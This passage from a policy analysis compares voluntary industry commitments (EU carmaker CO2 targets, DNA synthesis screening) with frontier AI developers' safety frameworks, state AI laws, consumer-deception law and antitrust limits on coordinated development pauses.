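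When a target applies to the industry's average, each company has a strong reason to leave the work to others. If a maker with 10% of sales cuts its cars' emissions by 20 g/km, the industry average falls by only 2 g/km. The maker pays the full cost, and nobody outside the industry can tell from the official reports that it did more than its rivals. The ICCT, a clean-transport research organisation, notes that the commitment set no binding share of the effort for each company.

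### Why the importers joined

In its commitment, ACEA assumed that other manufacturers selling in the EU would make an equivalent effort. The European companies worried that Japanese and Korean rivals could otherwise undercut them. According to WordDisk's *ACEA agreement*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, ACEA's members made 86.4% of the cars sold in Europe, so the importers mattered more for competition than for total emissions. ACEA did not make its promise conditional on the importers making one, but the Commission began negotiating with them anyway. The Japanese and Korean associations accepted the same target in 1999, with an extra year to reach it.

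Few carmakers of any size were outside the industry's voluntary commitments to cut CO2. Progress was still too slow, as the 2003 figures in IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) show.

| Manufacturers | Average in 2003 | Target | Yearly cut then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 163 g/km | 140 g/km by 2008 | 2.8% |
| Japanese | 172 g/km | 140 g/km by 2009 | 3.1% |
| Korean | 179 g/km | 140 g/km by 2009 | 3.6% |

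The Commission had said it would consider a law if the European carmakers missed an interim range of 165–170 g/km in 2003. Their cars' emissions were slightly below that range, but the carmakers were still behind schedule because the range left most of the reduction for the agreement's last five years.

Average CO2 emissions from new cars fell to 158 g/km in 2007, according to Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. WordDisk gives 153.7 g/km for the whole market in 2008. On the 2008 figure, the industry made about 70% of the promised cut. It is hard to tell how much of this the agreements caused, because they covered almost every new car in Europe, leaving no similar group for comparison. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

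### The binding regulation of 2009

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the promises with a legal target of 130 g/km, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It covered much the same products and markets, since it applied to new passenger cars registered in the EU wherever they were built. The main change was that each manufacturer became responsible for its own average.

The regulation adjusted each manufacturer's target for the weight of its cars, which addressed a long-running dispute between makers of large and small cars. Manufacturers could form a pool to meet a shared target, but they had to do so openly. Small manufacturers could apply for a different target. A company that exceeded its limit had to pay a penalty that grew with the excess.

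The ICCT says mandatory standards made a significant difference to emissions, which had fallen by only 0.6% to 2.2% a year between 1998 and 2006. The law continued to set limits after its first target. The European Commission lists a limit of 93.6 g/km for 2025 to 2029, although this is hard to compare with the old limits because it uses a newer test.

### DNA synthesis: the orders that members receive

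DNA synthesis companies make genes to order from a sequence the customer supplies. In 2009 five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a joint screening protocol. They compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and keep records.

The protocol's scope depends on both membership and the product. It binds only companies in the consortium, and the usual minimum length for screening has been 200 base pairs, the unit of length for double-stranded DNA. US government guidance from 2023 recommended lowering the minimum to 50 nucleotides, the equivalent unit for a single strand, by October 2026.

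The consortium has said for many years that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is the industry's own estimate, and it measures capacity rather than orders. It is best treated as a rough figure, because it has stayed the same while the market has changed a great deal.

Companies outside the consortium have not promised to follow its protocol, but some screen orders anyway because their governments recommend it or their customers expect it. The 80% figure therefore understates how much of the market screens orders, though it doesn't show by how much. Because one careless supplier is enough to make the harm possible, the practices of companies outside the consortium matter more than their small market share suggests.

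Governments can influence companies outside a voluntary agreement by setting rules for their customers. In 2024 the US government drew up rules under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders, whether or not those companies belonged to the consortium. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the rules.

No study of the protocol's effects is comparable to the research on chemical plants. Attempts at misuse are rare, and companies keep their orders confidential. Researchers can describe how much of the market the protocol covers but not how much harm it has prevented.

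### Which findings carry over to AI

The warning about audits probably applies best to AI. Under the White House accord, outside auditors will assess whether each company's own controls work. Responsible Care's auditors also looked at management systems that companies had designed themselves, and researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents. AI auditors could do better if they tested the models as well as reviewing the paperwork. The same concern applies to ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that resembles ISO 14001 and lets an organisation choose which parts of its business to certify.

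The finding that dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care applies only partly to AI. AI companies may also sign commitments to protect themselves from critics, so a signature is poor evidence of good conduct. But the AI signatories include most of the leading Western developers, which would attract critics' attention whether they signed or not, so the finding doesn't imply that AI signatories are more careless than other developers.

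The effects of AI commitments will also be much harder to measure. The chemical studies compared thousands of plants, while the Seoul commitments have 20 signatories and very few similar companies outside them. King and Lenox published their results 11 years after Responsible Care began. If an AI commitment took as long to evaluate, the models it covered would be very different by then.

Even with more companies, researchers would need something to measure. Carmakers and governments agreed to measure emissions in grams per kilometre, and American law made chemical plants report their emissions. AI has no equivalent measure of harm. Scores such as those that Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories measure what companies disclose. Benchmarks measure what models can do, and developers replace them often. Changing a measure caused problems even in the car industry, where a new emissions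 test raised the official figures by about 9% without any change in the cars and made it easier to confuse the targets under discussion. Serious incidents may be the best substitute because companies and regulators can count them, but they are too rare to show small improvements.

The main AI commitments have no close equivalent to the carmakers' collective target, because they give duties to each company. But the Commission's silence about individual carmakers and the secrecy of the American testing framework both make it hard to identify a company that does less than its rivals.

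The importers' decision to join is encouraging for commitments tied to a large market, but mainly for closed models, because their developers, like carmakers, need access to paying customers there. DNA screening is also a guide mainly to closed models, because a synthesis company can examine each order before shipping it, while the developer of an open-weight model never sees most requests.

Cooperation should be easier when there are few firms. King and Lenox cite the safety institute that American nuclear power companies formed. One detailed study judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had far fewer members than Responsible Care, but a government regulator could also punish companies that ignored it, and regulation limited competition between them. AI also has few firms, but they compete more, and the power of regulators differs between Europe and the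 United States.

The threat of a law helped persuade carmakers to make a stronger promise, and a similar threat could work for AI. But the Commission then gave the carmakers ten years to meet the target and set a checkpoint they could pass even while falling behind. Governments that use voluntary AI commitments as a trial before legislation would need much earlier checkpoints, with results for each company.

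## Clauses meant to widen coverage and keep firms in

A company that would lose customers if it alone were careful can promise to be careful whenever its rivals are too. Conveners can reward firms for joining, signatories can pass duties on to their customers by contract, and legislatures can make the main practices compulsory. Competition law limits the most ambitious arrangements, in which rivals jointly agree to hold back products.

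### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. For more than two years, its central promise did not depend on what other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that promise as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

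On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with two lists. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company expects to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the same split.

For some dangers, Anthropic's plans for itself are nearly the same as its recommendations for the industry. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation by using filters, access controls and protection against theft.

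Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own promises differ most for AI that could take over the work of a developer's research staff. It recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong case that even hackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also guard against its own employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full logs of critical development work, regular alignment assessments and risk reports that an outsider reviews. These steps are useful, but the company says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by itself, so its unilateral promise is weakest for the most capable models.

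Anthropic's reason is the free-rider problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The careful developer would be in the same position as the firm in the six-firm model that adopts the safeguard alone and loses 6.

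Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, defended it partly by pointing out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic's employees had never described the promise as conditional on other companies adopting similar policies. The critic thought the old text was clearly unconditional and called the change "massive".

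The old text gives both sides some support. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. But Anthropic stated the promise itself prominently, so the critic's reading was the natural one.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't keep. It is positive about the new risk reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The main concern it raises is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

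### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its rivals. Two of these situations involve "highly capable" models and can require Anthropic to delay a model.

| Who else has, or will soon have, a highly capable model? | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor, on clear evidence | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
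| One or more competitors, and strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| One or more competitors, and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards | Nothing specific |

The first row covers the case in which caution puts Anthropic at the least disadvantage, because no competitor is close enough to overtake it. But the duty to wait lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make the safety argument, it would have to wait for most of the six months and could then proceed with the argument unfinished.

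The clause in the second row gives rivals a modest reason to be careful, since Anthropic would then have to match their safeguards before going on. However, this duty applies only if every competitor near the frontier has strong safeguards, so one careless developer, perhaps in another country, would be enough to release Anthropic from it. An "all or none" rule has the same weakness if one firm will never take part.

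The last row describes the race that most worries people, and the appendix contains no duty to delay in that case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) explained that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Because this leaves the decision to Anthropic, rivals can't rely on a pause when they plan their own conduct.

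The remaining clause is broader but weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. The clause applies to any model, but it does not require Anthropic to delay a model while it catches up.

### What counts as a highly capable model

Under version 3.4, a model becomes "highly capable" if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also becomes "highly capable" if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

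Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in training compute each year, they would have to achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) instead.

The July revision narrowed the second test, which now requires progress to be twice as fast as both Anthropic's forecast and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If other obstacles slow progress, the threshold may not be met even though AI is doing a great deal of the work. METR, which assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, reported in November that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That finding alone would not trigger the duties to delay.

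Anthropic makes all these judgements itself. It acknowledges that it will often not know which situation it is in, because competitors' unreleased models and safeguards are mostly secret.

A separate rule applies if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must then both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The rule doesn't prevent companies from lowering their safety standards to compete, but it makes it harder for Anthropic's executives to do so quietly.

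### Making rivals' conduct visible

A conditional promise would work better if companies could see what their competitors were doing. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers.

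OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied with support but did not promise it. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they described, partly to protect trade secrets.

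Anthropic's next steps give a rough measure of how much further it would go if its rivals had to do the same. On 30 November it adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, so the current wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as he thinks wise, although the company may lengthen it. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January.

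These delays are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but they are short, and Anthropic chose their length. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of both companies pointed to their own pauses while asking for tighter rules.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

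That last condition sets a low minimum if the rival is very careless. On the invented scale for resistance to misuse, if a rival's release scored 20, OpenAI could drop from 90 to just above 20 unless another condition prevented it.

Google DeepMind's condition was more general. The February 2025 version of its framework recommended the safeguards to the industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. It did not specify what would release Google from the safeguards or how far Google could depart from them. The current framework still lets Google take rivals' public models into account.

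Anthropic's appendix, unlike the other two companies' clauses, describes cases in which the company would have to wait because its rivals are behaving well or because it has no rivals. OpenAI's clause covers only responses to bad conduct, though it sets out a clearer procedure for them. All three companies allow themselves to lower their standards at least part of the way toward a careless rival's, so lower standards at one could spread to the others, as GovAI fears.

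### Rewards for joining

The EU offers signatories of its Code of Practice a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

The second benefit is hard to value. A company with a turnover of €20 billion might face a maximum fine of €600 million. If it sees a 5% chance of that fine and expects signing to cut the amount by a fifth, signing is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × €600 million, or €6 million. This might pay for the extra paperwork, but it would hardly persuade a large developer to delay an important product.

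Enforcement has so far weakened the reward for signing. The Commission reportedly plans proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic even though both signed, and companies that refused to sign face questions based on the same chapters. Signing may still make the process easier.

The American testing framework rewards participating developers differently, by letting them choose, together with the government, which trusted partners get a covered model early. Early access is commercially valuable to the developer because a bank or software company that has built its systems around a model is likely to keep paying for it.

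A company outside the framework can normally choose its early customers without asking anyone, so a say in that choice appeals mainly to a company that expects the government to interfere anyway. OpenAI had reason to expect that in June, when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group. The incentive therefore depends on the same informal pressure that makes the framework hard to refuse, and it offers nothing to a developer that plans to publish its model's weights.

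Companies can create their own membership rewards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a consortium that uses the company's Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Its members share technical information and got exclusive access to a preview of the model. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, cites an argument that this exclusivity could break American competition law. Outsiders have more reason to join when they need the benefit more, but they also have a stronger complaint if members withhold it.

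### Duties passed on by contract

A signatory can also extend its promise to companies that never signed by writing terms into its contracts. Lawyers call a term that the customer must impose on its own customers a *flow-down clause*. Suppose that Larkspur, the invented signatory, offers its model through a cloud company:

1. Larkspur's contract with the cloud company forbids weapons work and requires the cloud company to impose the same rule on its customers.
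2. A software firm that rents the model accepts the rule and builds a research assistant with it.
3. The software firm puts the rule in its own terms of use, which a chemist accepts by opening an account.

If the chemist breaks the rule, the software firm can close the account. If the software firm does nothing, the cloud company or Larkspur can cut off its access. None of these companies had to join a commitment.

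Real contracts already work roughly this way. Businesses that use Claude through Amazon's cloud must accept Anthropic's rules on use. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy also requires the employee in charge of carrying it out, the responsible scaling officer, to review major contracts, such as those with deployment partners, for consistency with the policy. The policy does not specify which terms those contracts must contain, so a partner's duties depend on the negotiation.

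The chain depends on information passing along it, but Larkspur may never learn the chemist's name, and business customers often insist that the model's developer not keep their data. The software firm is best placed to see misuse but has the least expertise, and it loses a paying customer whenever it closes an account.

Contracts can also cover people who modify a model. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model on Larkspur's computers, Larkspur can inspect the training examples, test the new version and refuse to run it. Such terms are useful because the law covers few of those who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Larkspur's model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion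 tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21, or 5,000 times less.

A signatory that rents out chips could also use its contracts to require customers who train large models to publish a safety framework and test for dangerous capabilities. This would close the gap that arises when a non-signatory trains a model on a signatory's supercomputer. Customers could switch to a less demanding supplier, so the requirement would work best while large clusters remained scarce.

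Developers have no practical way to enforce any of these terms once users have downloaded a model's weights. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer can't cut off users who ignore it. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet in 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little else.

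### The legal minimum in California and New York

A statute is the surest way to cover firms that don't want to join. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn several voluntary practices into duties for large developers. Both laws determine coverage by testing the model and the firm.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
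| Model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also submit to the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Most voluntary testing commitments don't cover internal use. Developers below the revenue threshold must still publish a shorter report when they release a frontier model, and report serious incidents.

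SB 53 also closes some of the gaps left by loose drafting in voluntary texts. It combines the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company can't stay under the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. It counts later fine-tuning towards the compute total, which makes it harder to stay under the compute threshold by dividing training into stages.

The combined test still leaves gaps. Larkspur's present model was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it falls outside both laws whatever the company's revenue. If Larkspur trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations while earning $300 million a year, it would be a frontier developer in California but not a large one, and would not have to publish a framework. A start-up with billions from investors but no product to sell could be in the same position. Some start-ups dispute that the revenue threshold frees them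 from higher compliance costs, an article in Lawfare notes.

The penalties are also low. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine companies 3% of turnover. The laws probably influence companies more through publicity and the risk of further lawsuits than through fines.

A company can also keep its voluntary promises out of the legally binding document. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain rather than statutory sense, and that Anthropic handles legal definitions elsewhere. thezvi complains that this amounts to one submission for the law and another "for real".

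The separation may have an innocent explanation, since a company may want to revise an experimental policy without creating a legal dispute. But it disadvantages the public. California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the framework it published under SB 53, but would find it much harder to penalise the company for ignoring its appendix on competitors.

### When a broken promise is deception

American consumer law can sometimes make a voluntary promise enforceable. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The commission need not prove that the company meant to deceive. It has often used the act against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

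Safety promises are harder to fit to the test than privacy policies, because testing for bioweapons risks mostly protects people who aren't the company's customers. A regulator would have to show that customers saw the promise and cared about it. This would be easier if the company had advertised its testing to hospitals or banks that chose the model for that reason.

The wording matters too. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California let customers pursue claims that Anthropic had misled them by advertising subscriptions with "5x or 20x more usage". The judge thought that customers could take this as a monthly total, although Anthropic said it applied to each session. The ruling does not decide who is right.

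That dispute concerns usage limits, but it shows what makes a promise actionable. The advertisement contained a number that customers had paid for and could check. "We test every model for cyber risks before release" is similarly specific, while "We put safety first" is closer to what courts call *puffery*, vague praise that no reasonable buyer treats as a fact. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", so it would be difficult to argue that missing one had deceived anybody.

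Deception law can help enforce clear promises, but it also discourages companies from making them, because a precise promise creates legal risk. A company's lawyers can reduce that risk by adding "aim to", "where appropriate" or a condition about competitors.

Private customers can't sue under the federal act, so they have to use state consumer laws. In California, SB 53 fills part of the gap by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. A violation doesn't require that a customer relied on the statement, but only the state attorney general can seek penalties.

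### Why a joint delay may be illegal

Some commitments would work best if every leading developer agreed to hold back the same kind of model. Such an agreement may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means a court will condemn them without considering their benefits. Courts judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A bare agreement to restrict output is illegal *per se*, and a court could treat slower AI development as a restriction of output.

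A good motive may not protect firms from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers could argue that they are limiting a hazardous product rather than protecting prices, but this precedent would count against them.

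An agreement's design affects its legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger. An article in Lawfare argues that the legal exposure of such a scheme depends on how firmly it commits each company to stop. Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between a joint promise to slow down and joint safety research that lets each company set its own timetable.

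Most existing commitments are on the safer side of this line, since each company tests, secures and reports on its own models. Anthropic's competitor appendix probably is too, because a company that watches its rivals and decides alone how to respond has not made an agreement with them. But the protection depends on companies not discussing their responses, which makes conditional promises harder to coordinate.

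### The exemption that companies sought

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He said the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. He was asking for permission to discuss some subjects, not for a waiver covering every agreement the companies might make.

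The first official reaction was hostile. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported on 15 September that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson thought "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He feared that new rules would keep competitors out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate.

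Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance, and any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

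*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This request went considerably further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. It should not be attributed to every company that supported the essay, because OpenAI had said publicly that it saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety.

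Four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

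No judge has decided whether there was an agreement. In November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that SpaceXAI had failed to separate its case from the others. Even if the companies win, the suit may deter them from making public promises that refer to one another, since successful plaintiffs could collect three times their losses.

### The view that no exemption is needed

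Several current and former antitrust officials think existing law leaves enough room for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" needs no exemption. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room than the debate suggests.

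The best precedent for AI developers sharing safety information is a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, AI developers could tell one another about a new jailbreak or a flaw in a test environment. A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan.

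Competitors and campaigners have another objection. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, and both sides have an interest in the matter. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

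*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere risk of an antitrust investigation can deter cooperation that would benefit everyone. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. Another Lawfare article suggests that new guidance, which would not require action by Congress, could promise a rule-of-reason analysis for safety research done in good faith.

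The two sides are partly talking about different conduct. The sceptics are persuasive about sharing test methods, incident reports and security information. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on when to release a model or how fast to improve it. Those are the agreements for which an exemption would matter, and they are also the most open to abuse, because a joint delay protects the companies from competition whether or not it makes anyone safer.

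Legislation could avoid much of the problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limiting the speed of AI self-improvement. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby for a law together. If Congress then imposed a 60-day wait, developers would be obeying the statute and would not need promises from their rivals.
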